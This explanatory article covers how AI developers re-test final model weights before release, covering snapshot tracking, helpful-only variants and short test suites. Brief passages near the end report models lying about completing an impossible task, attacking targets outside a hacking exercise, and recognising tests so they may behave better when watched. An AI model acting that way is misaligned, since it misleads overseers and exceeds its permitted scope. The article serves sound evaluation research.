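# Confirmatory re-testing of final model weights before release

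## Why the released model can differ from the tested one

Confirmatory re-testing is a short round of mostly automated tests that an AI developer runs on the exact version of a model it is about to release. The developer usually does its slow, thorough safety work weeks earlier, with human experts and outside organisations, on a version still in training. Training then continues, so the public gets a somewhat different model from the one the experts examined. The re-test checks whether the earlier findings still apply. OpenAI's release of its model o1 in December 2024 shows what can go wrong without a re-test.

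When OpenAI launched o1, it published a system card reporting the model's safety tests. In it, OpenAI (2024) described the tested model as "near-final" and warned that figures for the production model might vary. This caveat takes up one sentence in a document of more than forty pages, and the results are labeled simply "o1". The most serious risks tested were hacking, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI rated each from Low to Critical and gave o1 an overall rating of Medium, the highest at which its policy allowed release. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, had also worked on an earlier version of the model.

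Readers assumed that the scores in the o1 system card came from the released model, and were puzzled that o1 did worse than o1-preview on some tests. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of competitions when given ten attempts at each, and o1 scored 13 points lower. On college-level hacking exercises, o1 solved 13% and o1-preview 25%. The analyst Dylan Patel publicly asked what OpenAI had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that these tests had used an earlier version that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better. The blogger Zvi collected the exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, after writing a whole draft on the assumption that the card described the released model. For o1-preview, OpenAI had used the version it deployed, so the charts compared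 a finished older model with an unfinished newer one.

Roon explained that OpenAI now had to write these cards very often, and that the risk tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. OpenAI (2025) gave a more formal reason eight weeks later, in the card for a smaller model called o3-mini. It said that the near-final and launched versions shared the same base model and differed only by small improvements from the last phase of training. OpenAI therefore carried over its conclusions from expert attack-testing and two human studies of persuasion on the near-final version, and ran all the other tests on the launched version.

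Critics of the o1 card dismissed the talk of pace, which the LessWrong post *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem* also singled out. Zvi objected that nobody had stated whether OpenAI repeated the risk tests on the released model, and that checking the released model is the purpose of such a document. OpenAI calls its risk scores a lower bound, because better prompting or more training might bring out more ability. A decision to release needs some confidence about the upper bound, and testing a weaker version is dangerous because it lowers the estimate further. Roon's defence works only if the tested model was at least as capable as the released one, and Roon had just said that it was not. None of this makes the Medium rating wrong. Zvi would have been surprised to see o1 reach High, and worried more that the same gap in testing would let a more dangerous model be released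 later. Zvi also guessed that METR had tested the final o1, although the card stated otherwise, so even a reader who had noticed the problem could be mistaken about who had tested which version.

### What changes late in training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model with most of the knowledge. Post-training turns the base model into a usable product. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward it for responses that score well, which shapes its skills and how it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. During training, they save copies of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Each saved copy is a snapshot, which OpenAI and some others call a "checkpoint". The final weights are the snapshot that the developer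 releases.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes testing many minor adjustments separately, then combining them into a single updated model, which the company evaluates for launch. The combined model may therefore exist only near the end of post-training, even if each adjustment has already been tested separately.

The o1 card gives some evidence of how much post-training can change a model when the base model stays the same, because OpenAI tested versions with and without the safety part of post-training. Adding that part raised o1-preview's rate of acceptable responses to requests in one category of sexual content from 57% to 97%. On questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, the two versions of o1 differed by only about 2 points, scoring 6 and 8 points above the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's same-base-model argument therefore looks fairly good for biological knowledge but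 poor for refusals.

It is even shakier for agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI attributed o1's weaker hacking scores largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, which is the kind of behavior post-training alters. METR judged that about 70% of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. If that estimate is right, a small late improvement in tool use could let the model use a good deal of ability it already had.

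Refusal scores also keep moving after a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update card lists results for successive versions of an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on deliberately difficult prompts. The numbers give the share of responses that broke no content rule:

| Category | At launch | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
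| Self-harm | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

Some of this is noise, as OpenAI warns, but a jump from 0.604 to 0.797 under one product name is hard to attribute to noise alone. The scores also don't all move in the same direction. The same card introduced new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while July versions with the same names stayed in use in other products. OpenAI distinguished the versions by month, tested the new ones for dangerous capabilities and gave them the same risk ratings as before.

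Even identical weights can perform differently under different settings. OpenAI tested its August models for refusals at the lowest reasoning effort, which most users get, and for dangerous capabilities at the highest. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the company's headline scores are the highest achieved at any effort level and may not match the performance of the model in ChatGPT.

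### Why testing starts early

A full evaluation, the complete set of safety tests before a release, has parts that run at very different speeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names four sources of evidence:

- automated evaluations, which software runs and scores;
- uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not, on the same task;
- red-teaming, in which outside experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model;
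- assessments by other organisations, which bring their own methods.

Developers often run some of these tests on a helpful-only variant, a version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. Anthropic usually tests several snapshots during training, then bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. It may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the state of the art.

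Developers can rerun an automated test as soon as a new snapshot exists, though some of these tests are slow. MLE-bench, for example, gives an agent 24 hours to develop a solution. Tests that rely on people take longer. For o1, six biologists answered long questions with the model's help over a week. Another 46 experts supplied thousands of comparisons between the model's answers and those of human specialists. Nine specialists in nuclear and radiological weapons first had to learn OpenAI's risk scale and complete a 20-question quiz, and additional experts reviewed any conversation the nine rated High or above. Red-teamers tested successive snapshots of o1 from October until early December, the month of release. For GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external red-teamers had access to snapshots for several months.

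If testing waited for the final weights, a finished model would sit idle for weeks or months. Starting early also gives the developer time to act on what it learns. If red-teamers find in October that a model reveals something it should not, the company can train against it before a December launch. The same discovery on the final weights leads to a delay or a hurried fix that produces new, untested weights.

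Commercial pressure also shortens the time available for testing. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3, then OpenAI's upcoming large reasoning model. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its 2023 launch, and one of them recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also covered the story, and Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025) reproduces Criddle's text.

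Criddle's sources also complained about the testing of snapshots. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". OpenAI replied that the snapshots it had tested were "basically identical" to what it launched. That may well be true of some models, but four months earlier Roon had attributed o1's disappointing scores entirely to the difference between the tested and released versions.

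The two complaints are also hard to resolve together. A tester who wants more time will generally have to accept an earlier snapshot, while one who insists on the final weights will have fewer days to test them unless the company delays the release. The GPT-4 tester's recollection is relevant because a one-week test will miss a danger that takes two months to find, even if the tested model is identical to the released one.

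### Testing in two stages

A developer can divide the testing between a late snapshot and the final weights. It runs the full evaluation on the late snapshot, called the reference snapshot, with as much time as the experts need. It also chooses a short suite, a fixed set of automated tests that should reveal any important changes since then. Once training ends, it runs the short suite on the final weights and compares the results with those of the reference snapshot, using the same prompts, tools and settings for both. If the scores agree closely enough, the findings of the full evaluation also apply to the final weights. Otherwise, the developer follows a rule that specifies what it must repeat.

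That rule needs a margin and a trigger, and the developer has to set both before it sees the final scores. The margin is the largest change in a score that the developer will accept without further testing. The trigger is a condition that obliges it to repeat the full evaluation. Suppose OpenAI had set a margin of five points on the college-level hacking exercises, where the near-final o1 scored 13%, and the released o1 had then scored 20%. (Both the margin and the 20% are invented.) The experts would have had to repeat the hacking evaluation because the score rose by seven points. Without a margin chosen in advance, someone with a launch date to meet would decide, after seeing the scores, whether a seven-point rise was large enough to matter.

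Developers could instead repeat every test on the final weights. This gives the most direct evidence, and it could be worth the wait for a model that may be close to a dangerous level of ability. But people familiar with OpenAI's custom testing told Criddle that it carried hefty costs in outside experts, specialised data, engineers and computing power, and a strict policy of repetition would incur such costs twice. Testing would also be hard to finish, because every serious problem it uncovers calls for a fix, each fix produces new weights, and a strict policy would require the full evaluation on those as well.

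A developer that has measured the behavior of only one snapshot is guessing when it calls another "basically identical." If the two really are almost the same, skipping the re-test saves effort and does no harm, but a short test suite is an easy way to check. The suite cannot replace slower testing, since a few automated tests would probably not have turned up what GPT-4's testers found after two months. Its purpose is to detect signs that the findings from the slower testing no longer apply.

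Current practice already lies somewhere between the extremes. Anthropic did not repeat its human trials on the final version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has its own rules about which updates it covers. The o3-mini release came close to the two-stage design, though OpenAI ran far more than a short suite on the launched weights. Gray Swan, a security company, had opened the near-final version to public attack on 4 January 2025, and attackers succeeded in 3.6% of attempts on average. OpenAI launched the later version on 31 January and judged that the earlier red-teaming conclusions still held. It cited the shared base model and the small size of the changes, but did not specify a margin that the launched version had to stay within.

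## Recording exactly which model is tested and released

A re-test compares two versions of a model, so whoever runs it must know exactly which two. A product name isn't enough to identify a version, because several snapshots can share it. A single snapshot can also behave differently depending on the software, instructions and filters around it. The developer therefore has to record both the weights it tested and the settings it used.

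### The weights file

The weights are the easiest part to identify exactly, because a developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the file that holds them. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one number in the file produces a different one. If the developer records the string when it saves a snapshot, when each test begins and when the product launches, it can later show which tests used which weights. An outside auditor can compare the strings without seeing the weights.

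The hash doesn't show how much has changed, since one altered number and a month of further training both produce an unrelated string. It also covers only the file. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which develops a way to prove that a registered model produced a given answer, uses SHA-256 hashes and lists what else a registry would have to fix, including the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model reads), the rule for choosing each next token, and the version of the software that runs the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a public model ID that commits a company to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. Anyone with an ordinary computer could check an answer against the ID without learning the weights. A developer re-testing on its own machines doesn't need such proofs, but it does need to record the same details.

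### How behavior changes while the weights stay the same

In 2024 users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same model file, which never changes. Users complained again in August and September 2025, and this time they were right, because the software that runs the model and delivers its answers had made them worse.

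InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's postmortem. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some answers from three models. A fault in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, disrupted next-token selection in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), some Sonnet 4 users had received worse answers since 5 August.

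Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so the quality of an answer could depend on which machine handled the request. A re-test on one kind of chip would have missed a fault confined to another. Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem, which the company attributed partly to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Numerical precision is another setting to record. Quantization stores the weights as less precise numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers. If a developer saves the rounded weights as a new file, the hash changes too. If the software rounds them while loading the original file, the hash stays the same, and the record won't show the change unless it lists precision separately. OpenAI's safety policy has an exemption for quantized models, but a tester still needs to know the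 precision at which a model was scored.

The product around the model matters as well. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its coding product, none of which touched the weights:

- On 4 March it lowered the default thinking effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, from high to medium. Users found the product less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
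- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The model became forgetful and chose odd tools.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, limiting the length of responses. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line.

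In response, Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of tests for every change to that system prompt and to have more of its staff use the exact public version of the product.

Sometimes the test settings differ from the product's on purpose, as with OpenAI's August models. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 Instant at low thinking effort, but the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) rates it High for hacking based on tests at the "xhigh" setting. OpenAI also gave the model a Linux computer with hacking tools installed and ran each exercise 16 times. These choices are sensible for finding the most a model can do. But if someone re-tested the final weights at low effort and compared the result with an earlier score at xhigh, any drop in the score might come entirely from the setting and could hide a real gain in ability.

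Outer safeguards, the filters and monitors that check requests and answers separately from the model, can hide a change in the model too. On OpenAI's hardest synthetic biology prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant avoided a violation in 48.1% of cases without the monitors, and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 89.4%. With the monitors on, the figures were 92.3% and 97.4%. Testing only the complete products would have shown a gap of 5 points instead of 41. A company can also change how the product behaves by updating a filter, even if the model stays the same.

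### Checking from outside which model is running

An outside evaluator can't hash weights it doesn't hold. If it tested a model in August through an API, the interface through which other programs send requests, and the developer launches in September, it can only compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned that comparison into a statistical test. The tester sends a set of prompts to both versions and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which the two have the same token. It then calculates a distance between the two groups of answers, A and B:

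distance = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

If one model wrote all the answers, answers from different groups match about as often as answers from the same group, and the distance is close to zero. To estimate how large the distance can get by chance, the tester repeats the calculation many times with both groups drawn from the reference model. The tester reports a difference if the original distance is larger than about 95% of those results.

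Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, prompting them with 25 Wikipedia extracts and collecting answers of up to 50 tokens. The test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%, but it was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. They then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per service. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta published. Some differed more than an entirely different model's answers would have.

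In another experiment, they gave a small Llama model 42 steps of extra training on computer code, and the test detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts were still Wikipedia extracts. Late post-training usually changes a model far more than that, so in a re-test this method would nearly always find that the final weights differ from the reference snapshot, which the developer already knows. It is better suited to checking that a service runs the weights it is supposed to run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial resellers of well-known models and flagged one reseller's GPT-5 as different from the official version, but warns that a pass covers only the sampled answers and does not certify the service.

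Services also change after an evaluator has finished. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 API services hourly for more than four months by recording the probabilities they gave for a single token. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, where users might expect the most stability. One provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that detects changes from the text of the answers alone. The method searches for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model sharply alters the output, and it costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

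A developer can compare its test machines with its production machines more easily by using the same random seed on both, which makes a model's partly random choice of tokens nearly repeatable. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to compare a service's output token by token with a trusted reference, and detects quantization, sampling errors and simulated software bugs. Running such a check before a re-test would show whether the test setup matches the one users will get.

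### Released weights or a helpful-only variant

Even with a perfect record, developers face a harder choice about which version to test. Released models refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a test of weapons knowledge may mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that it won't give it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* why the difference matters. An attacker can get past refusals by using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat them), retraining the model through a company's fine-tuning service, or stealing the weights. A helpful-only variant, which hasn't been trained to refuse, comes closer to what such an attacker would have, but it isn't released and its weights differ from the final ones.

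One option is to keep the final weights and change the scoring. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI did this on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, reporting one score that counted refusals as failures and another that counted them as correct. The model scored below the expert baseline of 80% on the first measure and just above it on the second. At those settings, its score without refusals must lie between the two. The method needs no new training and leaves no doubt about which weights produced the result. But when refusals are common, the range is too wide to be useful. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly and refuses another 60% could score anywhere from 30% to 90% without refusals. The method also doesn't suit a long task in which the model stops halfway, or a human study in which participants need a model that keeps helping.

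Testers can also look for prompts that make the final weights refuse less. Any success at the task then proves that the released weights have the ability. Failure is much weaker evidence that they lack it, because another prompt might have worked, and a convoluted prompt may make the model perform worse.

The most direct measure of hidden ability comes from a helpful-only variant made from the final snapshot, which keeps everything the model learned late in training. Bowen and colleagues note that developers may train refusals and other skills together, so an earlier version without refusals may not exist and the company has to build one. Doing so after training ends takes time just before the launch. The extra training can also leave some refusals in place or damage useful skills, and either flaw can make the variant understate the model's danger. Anthropic saw signs that its helpful-only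 variant of Claude Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic warned that weaknesses its red-teamers saw in open-ended scientific reasoning might be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant than in the released model.

The label "helpful-only" therefore isn't enough. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had tested models "without guardrails" that still refused requests, and that Anthropic had used "low-refusal" versions without defining how often they refused. A developer should measure the variant's refusal rate, then compare it with the standard version on harmless tasks that neither refuses. If the variant does noticeably worse, its scores on dangerous tasks are probably too low.

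Bowen and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. If a model refuses reliably but its helpful-only variant has dangerous skills, the company might offer the model through a restricted API but should not publish the weights. If the variant shows no dangerous skills but the standard version often complies with dangerous requests, the model may still be safe to release, though the company needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable one.

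A re-test is strongest when the developer runs the capability tests on a helpful-only variant of the final snapshot and the refusal tests on the final weights. A developer that has only an earlier helpful-only variant must argue indirectly, by showing that the standard versions of the two snapshots score alike on tasks that neither refuses and inferring that their hidden abilities are probably alike too. That inference fails if late training improved the model specifically at the kind of task it refuses.

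### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 involved all of these choices. The two products have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters for hacking, biology, chemistry and other subjects. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted and was available at launch only to a few vetted partners. When a filter stops a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Through the main API, Fable 5 blocks the request unless the customer has arranged a fallback.

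Because of the fallback, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests such as writing exploits. Both results are valid. Fable 5's scores measure what ordinary users can get, while Mythos 5's measure what the weights can do, which matters more if someone steals them or gets past the filters. Two days after the launch, Anthropic also revised its description of the filter for research on building AI models because it had changed how that filter behaved. The product therefore differed from the one tested, even though its weights and name were the same.

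The biological and chemical tests used more than one snapshot. Expert red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons used an earlier helpful-only variant. Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for its automated tests on novel weapons and for an exercise in which biologists designed crop defences, because refusals did not distort the results. In a system card footnote, Anthropic wrote that it had not directly compared the helpful-only variant with the final model but expected their dangerous capabilities to be "broadly similar".

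That expectation is plausible, but a re-test is meant to check such claims. Anthropic could have made the comparison by also running the automated novel-weapons tests on the earlier variant, since refusals were not a problem there. It had more reason than usual to do so, because it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its capability threshold for novel weapons but called this judgment much less clear than for previous models.

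### A record with one row per test

A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by keeping a table with one row for each test run. The example below is for an invented model. Each four-character code is the start of a file hash, and a helpful-only variant has its own code because it has its own weights.

| Test | Snapshot | Variant | Settings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology uplift trial | 4be1 (reference) | Helpful-only, 90ad | High effort, web search, filters off | 3–14 August |
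| Virology questions, v2 | 4be1 (reference) | Helpful-only, 90ad | High effort, no tools, filters off | 5 August |
| Virology questions, v2 | c27f (final) | Helpful-only, e613 | High effort, no tools, filters off | 2 September |
| Hacking exercises, v5 | 4be1 (reference) | Standard | High effort, Linux tools, 16 attempts, filters off | 6 August |
| Hacking exercises, v5 | c27f (final) | Standard | High effort, Linux tools, 16 attempts, filters off | 2 September |
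| Refusal prompts, v3 | 4be1 (reference) | Standard | Low effort, product prompt, filters off | 7 August |
| Refusal prompts, v3 | c27f (final) | Standard | Low effort, product prompt, filters off | 3 September |
| Refusal prompts, v3 | c27f (final) | Standard | Low effort, product prompt, filters v12 on | 3 September |

A full record would also give the precision, chip type, software version and exact system prompt for each row. The uplift trial is the only test here without a run on the final snapshot, so readers can see that its conclusion depends on those of the other tests.

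Both the test and the model need version numbers. OpenAI's launch card for GPT-5.5 Instant reported scores of 0.827 on hate and 0.703 on gore, but its later update card lists the launch version at 1.000 and 0.604. A change to the prompts or the grader might explain the differences, and a version number for the test would show whether either had changed.

The testing software should fill in the table as each test runs, because people writing it up afterwards make mistakes. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card because it had described a grading change for BenchCAD, a design test, that was not yet in place when the company ran the test.

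### What developers disclose

Readers outside the company usually see only the system card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for what such documents should report about chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Three of its 28 criteria cover most of the record described above: the exact model version tested, which safeguards were active, and how the developer drew out the model's best performance. If some details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent organisation, which then vouches for them in the report.

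Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation for any test. Reed and colleagues also show that a single setting can affect how models compare. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creator, SecureBio, required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A re-test with the easier format would have missed this difference.

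The standard is also limited because its first version covers only benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, and not uplift studies or red-teaming. It would help re-testing most if it covered these slow tests, because developers are most likely to run them on an earlier snapshot.

Recent system cards say more about versions, but not always consistently. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations in the catastrophic risks section on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it says several biology scores came from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI cites evaluations of "final checkpoints" as evidence that the model is unlikely to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It later says it did not run the self-improvement tests because GPT-5.5 Instant is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence tests.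 Each company's conclusion may be correct, but readers can't tell from the summary what evidence supports it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a comparison of eight companies in November 2025. The institute credits Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai with running their final rounds of safety evaluations on the released version of their models. It makes no such statement about Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which may mean only that they did not disclose which version they tested.

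The "final rounds" criterion is lenient because a company can meet it even if it did all its human studies on an older snapshot. The mark also doesn't depend on how much testing a company did. Z.ai earned the same mark as Anthropic and OpenAI with far less evidence, since the institute found no mention of Z.ai testing for hacking, autonomous AI research or scheming.

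## Choosing the tests for the short suite

Once a developer knows which two snapshots to compare, it has to choose the tests to run on both. OpenAI's safety policy is a useful starting point because it divides tests of dangerous capabilities into two kinds. Scalable evaluations are automated tests that estimate whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Deep dives are slower investigations that check the automated results, such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI runs scalable evaluations on every model the policy covers, and an internal safety group can request a deep dive if it needs more evidence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the policy uses both kinds because automated tests can keep pace with frequent releases, while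 experts make sure those tests measure the right things.

OpenAI uses automated tests to check whether a model's score is high enough to suggest danger, whereas a short re-test suite has to use the same kind of test to detect a difference between two snapshots. If both snapshots get full marks on a hacking test, the developer learns that the model is good at hacking but not whether late training made it better.

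### What makes a test suitable

The suite has to finish in hours because it runs between the end of training and the launch. With enough machines, a developer can run hundreds of tasks side by side, so the running time depends more on the longest task than on the number of tasks. Some tasks take far too long and belong in the full evaluation instead. For example, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a browser, then another 12 to adapt it to the official release.

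A re-test that cuts long tasks short can still compare two snapshots fairly, but it will miss an improvement that appears only in long runs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that performance was still improving at those limits.

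Software also has to do the grading. This is easiest when a question has a fixed answer, when hidden tests can check the model's code, or when the model must retrieve a "flag", a secret string it can reach only by breaking into the target. Open-ended answers usually need another model as the grader, which can introduce its own errors.

Results must be repeatable too. On UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% when each had five attempts per task. The margins of error were 12.9 and 19.8 points, so even the 19-point gap was uncertain. More tasks and more attempts would narrow the margins.

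How a test scores repeated attempts can also hide a change. On OpenAI's simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeds only 20% of the time has a 97% chance of passing (1 − 0.8¹⁶), so tripling its success rate to 60% would barely raise that chance. The average success rate is more sensitive. On long hacking scenarios from the security company Irregular, GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 and GPT-5.5 solved 7, but the average success rate rose from 9% to 26%.

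Starting scores should be well away from both zero and the maximum, so that they can rise or fall. The suite should also concentrate on what late post-training tends to change. The o1 results suggested that it changes refusals, instruction-following and tool use more than biological knowledge. A few knowledge questions are still worth including, because a sudden jump in those scores may point to a mistake in the test settings.

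### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The tests below come from the Astra card. The scores show which of them could still measure an improvement in a model as strong as Astra.

| Test | Size | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions | 55.8% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published lab protocols) | 108 questions | 41.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab protocols) | 156 questions | 48.4% |
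| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser's JavaScript engine) | 41 flaws, five attempts each | 100% |
| SRE-Bench (working out how compiled programs function) | 262 programs, four attempts each | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench (breaking out of restricted software) | 22 challenges | 45.5% |
| Internal research debugging | 41 real bugs | 78.1% |

The virology and ProtocolQA sets look best for biology, since OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to its useful limit. The next section discusses how well such questions predict the help a model gives to real people. These sets test answers more than actions, whereas *ABC-Bench* has agents write code for laboratory robots, design DNA fragments and try to evade the screening of DNA orders. Biologists with PhDs and coding experience averaged 24% on it, and the best model tested, Grok 3, scored 53%. Because these tasks require tools, they are more likely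 than a quiz to reveal a late improvement in an agent's skills.

Hacking tests become outdated fastest. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on real web applications, but had retired both by Astra's release less than five months later. ExploitGym, a larger replacement, has 869 challenges and gives credit only for a complete attack. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, so it is more sensitive when a model is not yet close to full marks. These tests need strong isolation even when time is short. Difficult ExploitGym problems were central to an incident at the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI now keeps the test environment offline during each run.

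PostTrainBench Lite tests AI research by giving an agent five hours and one Nvidia H100 chip to improve a small language model. It has 12 combinations of model and target test, so one pass uses up to 60 chip-hours and can finish in five hours on 12 chips. Debugging tasks probably need less chip time, because the agent mostly searches code and experiment records for a fault.

### Why refusals and behavior matter as much

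A decision to release a dangerous but useful model depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's highest risk level for hacking and released it with safeguards that include trained refusals. If late training had weakened those refusals, the release would have been harder to justify even if Astra's hacking skill had stayed the same.

Behavior can also get worse while ability improves. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, an increase that no test of programming skill would have revealed.

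A change in refusals can look like a change in knowledge. On 60 questions about practical laboratory work, Astra scored 63.3% with refusals counted as wrong and 90.0% with them counted as right. OpenAI attributed some large jumps in its biology scores mostly to safety training, because the model refused more often and refusals counted as right raise the score. If late training makes a model refuse more often, a re-test could show the same false gain. This is another reason to use helpful-only variants and to report the refusal rate beside every score.

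For refusals, a fixed set of harmful requests and jailbreaks gives the cleanest comparison because both snapshots get identical prompts. OpenAI's fixed set covers biology, violence and hacking. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. That half matters most in a re-test because a model may learn to resist familiar attacks without becoming safer in general. OpenAI also uses attackers that adapt over several turns, which is more realistic, but each snapshot ends up in different conversations, so a comparison needs more runs. The suite also needs harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

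Automated behavioral audits look for problems such as deception or ignoring limits. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model acts as the user and simulates the tools while another grades what the tested model does. UK AISI used an internal version of Petri to put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This small change in wording reduced the rate thirtyfold, so a re-test should reuse exactly the same scenarios.

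Models often notice that they are being tested. Apollo found explicit signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high effort setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A re-test should record how often both snapshots show these signs. If the final model recognizes tests more often, it may behave better in the suite without behaving better for users.

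### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by using real conversations. The developer samples recent chats with an older model, removes identifying details and deletes the last reply. The new model writes its own reply to each chat, and an automated grader checks the replies for problems. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed chats and 5.4% of real traffic as tests, compared with almost all conventional tests.

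OpenAI first tried pre-launch replays with GPT-5.4, using chats from GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes them mainly as a check for worrying regressions, which a short suite also needs. For GPT-5.5, the company used GPT-5.4's traffic and estimated that 0.056% of replies would break its harassment policy before any outer filters acted.

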